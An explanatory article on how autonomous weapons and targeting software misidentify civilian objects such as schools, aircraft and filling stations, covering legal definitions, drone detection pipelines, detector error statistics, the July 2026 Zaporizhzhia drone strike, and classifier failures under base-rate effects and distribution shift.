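# Target misidentification by autonomous weapons near civilian aircraft, schools and other protected sites

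## What the weapons are, what is protected, and what counts as a misidentification

Target misidentification means mistaking one thing for another and attacking it. For example, a missile crew might shoot down an airliner it believes is a bomber, or a pilot might bomb a school that his orders describe as a barracks. People made this error long before autonomous weapons existed, but software now does part of the identification. It may run inside a weapon that finds its own targets or in a headquarters program that proposes targets to staff officers.

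Since 1980, warships have carried guns that detect and shoot at incoming missiles without a person firing them, mostly over open water with few civilians nearby. More recently, armed forces have used machine learning, meaning programs that draw their rules from example data instead of from a programmer, to find vehicles, buildings and people on land, where there are also schools and clinics. After the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, US senators asked the Pentagon for answers.

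Misidentification does not explain every strike on a school or other protected site. A missile fired at a tank may miss and hit the house next door, or an officer may deliberately order a strike on a building they know is a hospital.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks a target without further human action. This definition follows US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, and the International Committee of the Red Cross uses a nearly identical one. Governments agreed on a description only on 4 September 2026, when a group of experts working under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted one by consensus, as the group's chair told the committee preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Lundgren and Wood (2026),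 in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report that the agreed text largely follows the American definition and adds that the system must be capable of causing loss of life. In November the convention's members gave the group two years to develop an instrument but did not give it a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

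Most of the difficulty in defining an autonomous weapon lies in deciding what "selects" means, because a person nearly always chooses the category of target. The operator gives the weapon a target profile, which is the set of sensed features or object classes to attack, and the weapon then looks for matches. The UN group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), counted such a weapon as autonomous even though a human had set the parameters. A later draft, from June 2026, excluded systems for which people determine the specific target or group of targets. So a munition ordered to hit any tank in a valley is autonomous, while one ordered to hit a particular tank is a guided weapon.

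A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or describes targets for people who then decide. The lawyer Sari (2026) writes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that at least one layer of human decision separates the system's output from any use of force.

Air-defence systems in automatic mode count as autonomous under the American definition. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on ships, searches for targets, evaluates threats, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) adds two larger American systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, which under defined conditions can also select and engage targets without a human pulling the trigger for each shot. Both run on conventional if-then code, so engineers can trace afterwards why a given input led to a launch.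 Britain took a narrower view in 2018, arguing that the Phalanx detects targets using parameters supplied by its controller but does not select them by its own reasoning. The risk to aircraft is the same under either view, but the British one would leave hardly any existing weapon classed as autonomous.

The clearest case of an autonomous weapon is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The Harpy looks for radar transmitters. An ordinary anti-radar missile fired at one particular radar also homes in on its emissions, but a person has already chosen that radar, and the homing only makes the missile more accurate. If its users widen the search area so that the missile can attack any radar of a given type, it becomes more like the Harpy. The classification therefore depends as much on how people use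 the weapon as on its hardware.

Drones with onboard image recognition are harder to classify for the same reason. Several Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" modules that take over when jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone. If the pilot has already marked a vehicle and the module only keeps the camera on it, the pilot selected the target. If the module is allowed to choose a new target after the link drops, the drone is an autonomous weapon from that moment. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, think that many such drones will often not be properly autonomous, though they keep the capability. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports a claim by the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that drones in a Ukrainian test had full authority to select and strike targets. His claim deserves some caution because he develops drones. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed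 the test, and its official position is that it fields no such systems.

Targeting software such as the Pentagon's Maven is classed as decision support. Maven uses image recognition to mark objects of interest in drone video and satellite pictures, and analysts decide what to do next. Israel's Gospel system proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and another Israeli system, Lavender, ranks people.

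The boundary between autonomous weapons and decision support is less clear than the definitions suggest. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls the Pentagon's definition "functional, not physical" and recommends updating it. A functional test makes it hard to classify a system in which a program picks the targets, an officer approves each one within a few seconds, and a missile flies wherever it is sent. Formally this is decision support, but Sari accepts that some automated tools may reduce the operator's role to confirmation. The system's label is therefore less useful for tracing an error than a record of who or what acted at each step.

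### One attack, step by step

Suppose an air force wants to clear a valley of enemy air-defence radars using a Harpy-type munition. Officers first decide that this class of radar is a lawful and useful target. Technicians then load a library of the radar's known signals, which serves as the target profile, and an operator chooses the area and launches the munition.

From here the machine acts alone. It searches by flying over the area with its receiver on. It detects a transmission when the receiver registers a signal above the background noise. At that point the software has only a signal and an indication of where it came from. It then classifies the signal by comparing it with the library. A drone with a camera classifies an image instead, giving it a label, such as "tank", and a confidence score, which may not equal the probability that the label is right. If the software labels a non-target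 as a target, engineers call the result a false positive.

A match with the target profile counts as approval to attack, so nobody decides whether to strike this particular radar. The operator made the only human decision earlier, by setting the profile and the area. Sari therefore argues that no one can fully discharge the legal duty to verify a target at the moment of launch. The munition then steers itself onto the transmitter, and its warhead explodes on impact, sending fragments into anyone nearby.

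A missile strike on a building follows a different route to the same end. NATO's procedure for planned strikes, which Sari sets out in detail, does nearly all the selecting in offices:

1. Analysts locate a site, describe it and state its function, often with software that sifts images and intercepts. The site goes on a candidate list.
2. Reviewers check whether the intelligence is accurate and current.
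3. A formal validation asks whether the site is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack. The site then goes on the joint target list, the restricted list or the no-strike list, a database of places that may not be attacked without special review.
4. Commanders rank and approve the targets that remain.
5. Before firing, the unit that carries out the strike must positively identify the object as the validated target.

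For urgent targets the staff runs through a shortened version, with less time and sometimes less detail.

A cruise missile with fixed coordinates flies to them without searching for, detecting or classifying targets on the way. If the target file describes a school as a barracks, nothing on board can detect the error. Sari finds no system that yet automates the entire target selection process, and he singles out checking intelligence as hard to automate because it depends on judging how far to trust a source.

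### Which objects the law protects

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 52 defines civilian objects as all objects that are not military objectives, and it prohibits attacks on them. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Further rules apply to some objects.

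| Object | Main rule | How protection ends |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, schools and other civilian objects | Additional Protocol I, Article 52 | The object becomes a military objective, for instance because troops move in |
| Hospitals and medical units | Fourth Geneva Convention, Articles 18–19; Additional Protocol I, Articles 12–13 | Someone uses them, outside their humanitarian function, for acts harmful to the enemy, and a warning goes unheeded |
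| Monuments, works of art and places of worship that form part of the heritage of peoples | Additional Protocol I, Article 53; Hague Convention of 1954 | The object becomes a military objective; under the Hague Convention, only imperative military necessity lifts the protection |
| Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations | Additional Protocol I, Article 56 | Even as military objectives they stay off limits if an attack may release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. A narrow exception covers regular, significant and direct support of military operations that an attacker can end in no other feasible way |
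| Civil aircraft in flight | Chicago Convention, Article 3 *bis*; in war also Additional Protocol I, Article 52 | In war, military use can make the aircraft a military objective; Article 3 *bis* leaves states' rights under the UN Charter, such as self-defence, untouched |

In 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, states added Article 3 *bis* to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The article requires every state to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Another article of the convention preserves the freedom of action of states at war, so in an armed conflict the protection of civil aircraft depends more on the rule on civilian objects.

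For much of the table, protection depends on how a site or object is being used, which is what sensors are worst at detecting. A school where soldiers are sleeping can look the same from above as one with children in it. A recognition system that correctly labels the building a school has therefore not established whether anyone may attack it.

Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, school or place of worship, is not making an effective contribution to military action. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but in 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

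The presumption in Article 52(3) helps only when somebody doubts. It does not help when an officer reads "barracks" in a tidy, well-sourced file and so has no doubt. Nor does it help when a drone's classifier returns "rocket launcher" with a score of 0.97, unless the designers have programmed the drone to break off in certain conditions. The article gives no percentage at which doubt begins, and a confidence score would be a bad substitute because a classifier can be wrong and still score high. The wording also concerns the *use* of an object that is normally civilian, so it fits less neatly when the question is whether the building is a school at all.

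### Five kinds of wrongful strike

The Pentagon's 2012 directive, in the passage that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published, lists causes of "unintended engagements", including human error, failures in human-machine interaction, malfunctions, lost communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks. Sorting misidentifications by which fact about the target was wrong is more useful for choosing safeguards than sorting them by cause, because a coding error might produce a wrong label in one weapon and a wrong position in another. The examples are invented.

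| Kind | Example | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | A drone looking for rocket launchers dives on a lorry loaded with drainpipes | A classifier that engineers have trained and tested on such lorries, or a person who looks at the picture |
| Wrong or outdated data | A missile hits exactly the building in the file, a barracks that became a clinic four years ago | Newer information about the building, and someone whose job is to ask for it |
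| Wrong place | Under jamming, a drone searches a village six kilometres from the army camp it was meant to search | A second, independent fix of its position, and a rule to turn back without one |
| Collateral hit | A munition destroys the right radar, and the blast kills patients in the ward across the road | An estimate of civilian harm before launch, a smaller warhead, a different hour |
| Civilian object chosen on purpose | A commander enters ambulances as the target profile | Subordinates who refuse, and courts |

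Wrong class and wrong data are misidentifications in the full sense, because a person or system has a false description of the object. A strike in the wrong place is also a misidentification if a description that was true of the camp is applied to the village. Collateral hits and deliberate attacks involve no mistake about what the target is. A collateral hit can also be lawful. The law requires precautions and forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, but it does not forbid all incidental harm.

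One safeguard cannot replace another. A better image classifier would not have protected the clinic, because the missile used no images of its target, and the building would have matched the photograph on file anyway. Up-to-date records of every clinic would not have saved the lorry. A software boundary meant to keep the drone out of the village fails if jamming has corrupted the drone's estimate of its position. If the commander is deliberately targeting ambulances, better recognition makes the weapon more effective at committing that crime.

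The five can look identical from outside. Any of them could leave a crater in a school playground, and telling them apart requires the target file, the weapon's logs and the orders.

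## How a drone's camera system picks out a target on the ground

A drone that mistakenly attacks a lorry carrying drainpipes has usually done most of its work correctly. It reached the right valley, detected a vehicle on the road and tracked it all the way down, and its only error was to misidentify the vehicle. Separate pieces of software handle navigation, detection, tracking and identification. For each one, people make some decisions before launch and leave the rest to the onboard computer, so anyone investigating a mistaken strike has to find out which piece failed.

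### From launch to impact

A drone must first navigate to the target area, which is hard in Ukraine because jammers can cut off both satellite navigation and the pilot's radio link. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* puts the number of jammers along the front in the tens of thousands. Map matching is one way to navigate without either signal. Before launch, technicians load pictures of the ground along the route, each tied to known coordinates. In flight, the computer compares the camera's current view with the stored pictures and takes the best match as the drone's position. Jammers can't block this method because it uses no radio signal. However, ground under snow may match poorly with a picture taken in summer, and one row of apartment blocks can look a lot like the next.

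Much like a cruise missile, a drone with only map matching flies to a point that somebody chose and does not select targets itself.

A drone needs an object detector to select a target on board. The detector is a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions of numerical settings. Long before launch, engineers train it on images in which people have drawn a box around every object of interest and labelled it with its class. Training adjusts the settings until the network's own boxes and labels resemble the human ones. In flight, the network takes in a video frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. For a frame of a village road, the list might read "lorry, 0.91", "lorry, 0.62" and "rocket launcher, 0.71".

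Training also fixes the set of classes the network can assign. If that set doesn't include ambulances, the network will either draw no box around an ambulance or label it as something else. Some newer detectors replace the fixed set with a list of words supplied by the user, but that list can also leave out ambulances.

The software then discards every box whose score falls below a threshold that people chose in advance. The rocket launcher on the village road stays on the list if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.8. If several boxes remain, another stored rule picks one. In the simplest design, these two steps are the entire on-board "decision" to attack, and neither takes into account whether the launcher is in a hospital courtyard or whether people are walking past it. A designer could add a rule that breaks off the attack when the detector also finds people nearby, but that rule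 would depend on how reliably the detector finds people.

A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame so that the system treats them as one object. This lets the system ignore a label that appears only for an instant because of a shadow, and it lets the drone follow a moving object. Tracking does not correct a wrong label, so if the detector has labelled a lorry as a launcher, the tracker will follow the lorry. Trackers can also jump from one vehicle to another when two pass close together, and the drone then attacks a vehicle that no rule selected.

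During terminal guidance, the last stretch of the flight, the computer steers to keep the tracked object in the middle of the picture until impact. In the "last mile" modules sold in Ukraine, tracking and terminal guidance may be the only steps that run without a person. Steering towards an object is a different task from avoiding obstacles in the way, so a drone can label its target correctly, track it steadily and still fly into a wall.

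### Counting a detector's mistakes

Engineers describe a detector's mistakes with two numbers, precision and recall. In an invented example, they test a detector on footage that shows 50 rocket launchers and 1,000 other vehicles.

| | Labelled "launcher" | Not labelled "launcher" |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket launchers (50) | 40 | 10 |
| Other vehicles (1,000) | 20 | 980 |

Precision is the share of the software's "launcher" labels that are right, which is 40 / (40 + 20), or 67%. Recall is the share of the real launchers that the software finds, which is 40 / (40 + 10), or 80%. The 20 other vehicles in the table are false positives, lorries that the software labelled as launchers and that an autonomous weapon would attack.

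Plain accuracy, the share of all objects that the software sorted correctly, does not show this. Here it is 1,020 out of 1,050, or 97%, even though the detector is wrong about one attack in three.

Raising the threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall. A higher threshold might leave 25 correct labels and 5 false ones, which would raise precision to 83% and lower recall to 50%. An army that badly wants to destroy launchers has a reason to prefer the lower threshold.

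Precision also depends on where the detector is used, even if the software stays the same. In a district with 5 launchers and the same 1,000 other vehicles, the original detector would label 4 launchers correctly and 20 other vehicles wrongly at the same error rates, so its precision would fall to 17%. In a town with no launchers, every "launcher" label would be false. A single precision figure is therefore of very little use for predicting how the weapon would behave near a school unless the manufacturer also describes the test footage.

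### Off-the-shelf detectors on military footage

Armed forces rarely publish such numbers for their own weapons. The nearest public substitute is a test of free, civilian detectors on footage of tanks and soldiers. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026) reports such a test, run with money from the European Defence Fund to find out whether expensive military training data is still needed. The researchers work for institutes such as TNO in the Netherlands and for arms manufacturers including Kongsberg and Rheinmetall.

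The test footage came from a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway. It comprises 3,316 frames from 80 videos, in which annotators marked 5,414 people and 5,269 vehicles. The vehicles include T-72 tanks, armoured personnel carriers and self-propelled howitzers, along with ordinary cars and vans. Trees or rain partly hide some of them. Only the project's partners hold this footage, so no public model can have been trained on it. This makes the results easier to trust than those of many benchmarks, whose test images may have leaked into the training data.

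The team tried eight families of detector. Six belong to the YOLO series, which is popular because it is fast, and two to a newer design called DETR. They tested every model twice, once as downloaded (zero-shot) and once after further training (fine-tuning) on VisDrone, a public collection of drone footage from Chinese cities and suburbs. VisDrone contains no tanks, but it shows small vehicles from above.

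Their main score is average precision, which summarises a detector's precision across the whole range of recall, from a strict threshold to a lax one. A box counts as correct only if it fits the object well enough: the area that the software's box shares with the human-drawn box must be at least half of the total area that the two boxes cover. The results for four of the models, in per cent:

| Model | From the air, as downloaded | From the air, fine-tuned | From the ground, as downloaded | From the ground, fine-tuned |
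|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR, larger version | 18.7 | 25.8 | 29.7 | 21.9 |
| RT-DETR, medium version | 17.5 | 27.1 | 26.9 | 18.9 |
| YOLO-World | 15.8 | 19.2 | 28.3 | 14.6 |
| YOLO11 | 13.3 | 18.8 | 26.7 | 10.6 |

These scores are poor. Fine-tuning on the Chinese footage improved every model's scores on views from the air but lowered them on views from the ground. The size of the object mattered even more. Under stricter rules for how well the boxes must fit, the downloaded models scored between 50% and 59% on large objects and below 8% on small ones, which fill less than a square of 32 by 32 pixels. No model reached 10% on small objects filmed from the air under either kind of training. A target looks this small to a drone's camera when the drone is still far away and has the most time to turn back.

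Some of the points lost in the 27% average precision score come from boxes that fit badly, so the score does not mean that the software was wrong 73% of the time. The human annotators included a tank's gun barrel in the box, while the civilian models often left it out, and Liezenga and colleagues wonder whether that would matter to a soldier. All the air footage comes from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the comparison between the two viewpoints also reflects differences in landscape and weather.

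The larger problem for studying misidentification is that the scoring did not distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. The civilian models had no class for "tank", so the team merged all types of vehicle into one class, "vehicle". For models trained on one of the public datasets, this class included the original labels "ambulance", "fire truck", "sailboat" and "hot-air balloon". A model scored a point for drawing a box around a T-72, and would have scored the same point for a box around a delivery van. The study therefore measures whether software can find a vehicle or a person at all. It does not measure how often software makes errors that could get civilians killed, such as mistaking a bus for a troop carrier.

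Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge that a human operator would still have to judge what threat a detected vehicle poses, and that they did not intend the models for operational use. They conclude that training on military footage remains crucial. Armies and manufacturers that own such footage should get better scores than these, though the study cannot show how much better.

Katrina Manson reported the best-known public comparison between military software and people in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024). The figures came from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used the Pentagon's Maven software in exercises. The corps's human analysts correctly identified objects such as tanks about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, which fell below 30% in snow. These figures, which news reports still repeat, describe the software of early 2024 and don't measure what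 the Pentagon uses now. They also don't separate tanks that Maven missed from other objects it labeled as tanks, and only the second kind of error endangers bystanders. An analyst using Maven can reject a wrong label, but nobody can do so on a drone that has lost its radio link or never had one.

### The V2U and the Molniya

Russia appears to have tried out on-board target selection with the V2U, a loitering munition. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* dates its first use in combat to February 2025. Khomenko (2025), in *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control*, describes what seems to be the same weapon, first used in a few strikes on the city of Sumy that month and later on several parts of the front. The Ukrainian state backs Khomenko's outlet, as it does many of the sources on these drones.

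The Molniya is cheaper. 24 Канал's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ* describes it as a small fixed-wing drone that Russia can build in large numbers, with a range of 30 to 60 kilometres and up to 5 kilograms of explosive. On 1 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, announced that a Molniya without a control antenna had struck a Ukrainian facility. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* quotes him as saying it carried only a camera and a computer, which he had previously seen only on the V2U. He believes Russia uses the V2U to train its neural network.

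Within days Beskrestnov spoke of mass use in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine less than 20 kilometres from the front. He warned that pocket drone detectors, which pick up radio signals, would no longer save anyone. He has also said that autonomous target selection is at an early stage of combat testing on both sides. This is hard to reconcile with "mass use" unless most of the new Molniyas were flying programmed routes and only some were choosing targets. His stated purpose was to alert the public, so his warning is weak evidence of how many drones were used.

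### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On the morning of 6 July, Russian drones attacked filling stations in Zaporizhzhia. That evening, Шподарева (2026) reported in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* that, according to the regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, a drone had hit the grounds of a filling station and damaged the cars there. The emergency service counted two dead and nine injured, among them an eight-year-old boy.

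Seven weeks later the New York Times published an investigation into the attack. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) summarised the finding on 24 August, saying experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop. The death toll had by then risen to three. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

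According to this later account, operators launched the drone towards a particular filling station and let the software choose the exact aim point. Its makers had trained the software to recognise objects such as propane tanks. Before reaching a tank, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, Tom's Hardware reports. The governor had said the drone hit the station's grounds. The two versions may describe the same explosion, since the building stood next to the station and fragments could have reached the cars, but nobody has publicly reconciled them.

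Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, told the New York Times that "machines are making decisions to strike." The evidence for this varies widely in strength, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets it out piece by piece.

The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. This is good evidence that no pilot was steering, but only weak evidence about whether the drone chose its own target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route.

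Investigators also found a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin, which sells for a few hundred dollars and is powerful enough to analyse video. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were genuine, and said it does not sell them in Russia and cannot track resold ones. The module can run an object detector, but it could also be used only for map matching. Ukrainian investigators have linked it to four Russian weapon families, one of them a cruise missile. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS called the module the best proof that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI, a claim that does not extend to what happened on 6 July.

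The strongest evidence comes from the module's software, which Ukrainian specialists could open because it was not encrypted. They reported finding terrain images for navigation and code that showed which classes of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack. Propane tanks are the class that Meduza, Tom's Hardware and The Insider all name. Local authorities also list filling stations and fuel pumps among the autonomous drones' targets, according to Rzeczpospolita, but attacks on these places do not show that the code includes them as classes. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said the system's makers had programmed it in advance and trained it in virtual reality to follow specific objects.

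Almost all of this comes from Ukrainian officers, officials and specialists. Reporters saw two other drones that had come down largely intact and photographed the computer inside each. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii does not appear in the New York Times article. The evidence for the radio silence, the contents of the code and the link between that code and this explosion comes only from the Ukrainian side, which has an obvious interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. The account may still be true. It is detailed, and Nvidia's confirmation supports a part of it that outsiders could check. In Rzeczpospolita's version, Bondar said the strike would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings hold up.

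Investigators seldom get even this much evidence. Small Wars Journal argues that weapons without a data link leave little behind, since there is no operator's log or video feed to examine. Its example is the Ukrainian test, unconfirmed by Kyiv, in which ten drones reportedly cut their links near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. In Zaporizhzhia, the Russians had left the computer unencrypted. If they had encrypted it, the Ukrainians would have had only a circuit board and the absence of an antenna to go on, and the case for autonomous targeting would be much weaker.

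### Did the drone misidentify anything?

The drone probably did not misidentify its target. Nothing in the published account suggests that the operators or the software mistook one object for another. The operators sent the drone to a real filling station, and the software was set to find propane tanks, a sensible target if the aim was to burn the station down. The drone failed to reach its aim point because it hit a building on the way. On a test range, the same detector might score 100% for precision, because everything it labelled a propane tank would be one.

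Misidentification could also have caused the crash. If the detector had drawn a "propane tank" box around something on the apartment building, the drone would still have flown into the wall, and the damage would look the same. The video or the list of detections from the last seconds of flight could show whether this happened, but the published accounts mention neither. They attribute the crash to the building being in the way.

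The events of that week make it unlikely that the operators themselves mistook the station for something else, such as a military fuel depot. ТСН's *Окупанти від ранку гатять по АЗС* describes a Russian campaign against filling stations across several regions, in response to Ukrainian strikes on refineries in Russia and on lorries taking fuel to Crimea. Russian forces hit filling stations in the Sumy region four times in the night before 3 July alone. They did not need image recognition to carry out the campaign. At Izium on 5 July they apparently used rocket artillery, according to 24 Канал's *Ворог атакував Запоріжжя*, and killed a 19-year-old station worker. Since several kinds of weapon hit filling stations within a few days, the most likely explanation is that people had chosen them as targets.

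That makes the Zaporizhzhia strike a deliberate attack on a civilian object, unless the station was a lawful target. A station that fuels army lorries might be one, but the accounts mention no military use of this station, and Article 52 of Additional Protocol I also prohibits reprisals against civilian objects. If the station was a lawful target, the three deaths were collateral, and the legal question would be how much harm the operators should have expected from flying an experimental drone past an apartment building in the morning. In either case, a more accurate target detector would not have saved anyone. Software that could recognise a building in the drone's path might have saved these three people, but the drone would then have reached the propane.

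The choice of class still matters for other places, because propane tanks also stand behind hospital kitchens and village schools, and a detector gives them the same label there. Only the navigation limited this drone's search to a filling station. If map matching had put the drone in the wrong district, the detector could have found a real propane tank there.

Zaporizhzhia has since hung about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, which catches a drone regardless of what its software has recognised. People have also propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the image recognition and lower the detector's recall, so that it misses tanks that are there.

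## Why classifiers mistake protected objects for targets

The software is only part of the reason. In most places where a weapon might search, valid targets are a tiny minority of the objects, so even a low error rate on the other objects produces many false alarms. For example, the precision of the hypothetical rocket-launcher detector described earlier fell from 67% to 17% in a district with fewer launchers.

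### How rarity produces false alarms

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects in a district, including lorries, sheds, houses and schools, and only 50 are valid targets. If it finds 95% of the valid targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, it will raise on average 47.5 correct alarms (0.95 × 50) and 99.5 false ones (0.01 × 9,950). About a third of the 147 alarms are therefore correct.

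Bayes' rule gives the same result in general form:

P(target | alarm) = P(alarm | target) × P(target) / P(alarm)

The numerator is 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.00475. The denominator adds the probability of an alarm from a target to the probability of an alarm from something else, which gives 0.00475 + 0.01 × 0.995 = 0.0147. Dividing the two gives 0.32, so an alarm has about a 32% chance of coming from a target.

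People easily misread "finds 95% of targets, with 1% false alarms" as meaning that an alarm from the detector is almost certainly right. Both percentages give the chance of an alarm when it is already known whether the object is a target. An attacker who gets an alarm needs to know the chance that the object is a target.

Odds make it easier to see which improvements would help. Before the alarm, the odds that an object is a target are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. An alarm is 95 times as likely for a target as for anything else, so it multiplies the odds by 95. They become 95 to 199, which means the object is still probably not a target.

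| Change to the example | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 99.5 | 32% |
| The detector finds every target | 50 | 99.5 | 33% |
| The false alarm rate halves to 0.5% | 47.5 | 49.75 | 49% |
| The district holds 500 targets instead of 50 | 475 | 95 | 83% |

Detecting more of the targets barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. For nine in ten alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 1,900 non-targets.

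The average false alarm rate also doesn't show which objects the detector flags. Suppose 20 of the 9,950 non-targets are schools. If the detector flagged 1% of them, it would flag a school in about one such district in five. If schools looked so much like barracks that it flagged 30% of them, it would flag six in this district, but the overall false alarm rate would rise only from 1% to 1.06%. Several mechanisms can concentrate errors on particular objects in this way.

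### Objects without a class of their own

A closed-set classifier assigns every input to one of the classes its designers fixed before training. If those classes are barracks, warehouse and fuel depot, it must label a school as one of the three. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes traditional classification methods as working this way. A drone's detector can also ignore a school that resembles nothing on the list.

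The usual last step of a classifier, called softmax, makes the problem worse. The network first computes a raw score z for each class. Softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

p(class i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

The classifier's confidence depends only on the differences between its raw scores. Suppose a real barracks gets raw scores of 12, 7 and 6 for barracks, warehouse and depot, and a school gets 2, −3 and −4. The school matches all three classes much less well, but the gaps between its scores are the same, so the classifier labels both buildings "barracks" with a confidence of 0.99.

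In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) trained a classifier on 50 aircraft variants and then showed it photographs of 50 others. Some photographs of the unseen variants scored 0.9 or higher. A standard score threshold accepted 86.9% of these as a known type, even though it was strict enough to reject 47.5% of the photographs of known types. As an example of such a confusion, they mention an unseen variant that looks like a C-47, the military version of the DC-3 airliner.

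The 86.9% applies only to unseen aircraft with high scores. In a similar test with birds, the threshold accepted 44.2% of the high-scoring photographs of unseen species but 16.3% of all photographs of unseen species.

Adding a "school" class would help a classifier recognize schools that resemble the ones in its training data, but it would not help with other kinds of buildings that nobody thought to include.

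### How radar images differ from photographs

Much of the evidence on how classifiers cope with new conditions comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR). An aircraft or satellite sends out microwave pulses as it moves, and a computer combines the echoes into an image of the ground. Armed forces like SAR because it works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews some 260 works on recognising vehicles, ships and aircraft in such images.

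Brightness in a radar image shows how strongly a surface sends microwaves back, not its colour, though the image can look like a grainy black-and-white photograph. The grain, called speckle, arises because echoes from many small reflectors add up or cancel out within each pixel. Tall objects appear to lean towards the radar because their tops are closer to it, so the image of a tree can cover the lorry parked beside it. Turning a vehicle slightly can change which parts return the strongest echoes. As a result, two images of the same lorry may differ a lot, and images of different vehicles may look alike.

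MSTAR, the field's standard test, is a collection of images that the US military released in the 1990s. It shows ten types of military vehicle, mostly on one grass site. Zhou and colleagues list results for it that rise from 90% in 2001 to 99.95% in 2025, but they warn that such scores often reflect tuning to the data set. They report that recognition still degrades when the viewing angle, the sensor or the vehicle's configuration changes. They add that labelled images remain scarce and expensive, and that common types crowd out rare ones in training. They list rejecting unknown objects and producing confidence scores that match real accuracy as future work.

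The reviewers work at China's National University of Defense Technology, and several of them built a rival to the MSTAR data set, so they have some incentive to call MSTAR too easy. But an experiment by a researcher in Arizona supports their criticism.

### New surroundings, angles and sensors

Distribution shift is a difference between a classifier's training data and the data it processes in use. It causes errors because training reinforces any feature that separates the classes, whether or not the feature belongs to the object. If every tank in the training pictures stands on grass and every bus on asphalt, the classifier learns to treat grass as evidence of a tank and may mistake a school bus parked on a lawn for one.

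To test whether a network needs to see a vehicle to identify it, Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicle in every radar image and trained a network on the rest of the image. On the MSTAR dataset, the network still identified the missing vehicle correctly in 73.3% of images, compared with 10% for guessing. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, introduced a newer dataset that covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings. On that dataset, the network was correct in 63.3% of images without the vehicle, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

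Shaya then changed the surroundings. A network trained on complete images from sandstone and bare soil identified 96.8% of the vehicles in further images from the same places, but only 22.8% among factories, city streets and woodland. Accuracy in these new places rose to 30.8% when the training and test images showed only the vehicle, so the background had reduced accuracy there.

The background explains only part of the drop. Even the network shown only vehicles fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. Some background remained in its images because the visible square was larger than most of the vehicles. But the vehicles' own echoes also changed. Liu and colleagues describe how buildings and roadside trees shield a vehicle from the radar or add their own echoes. The figures for familiar surroundings may also be inflated, since radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical.

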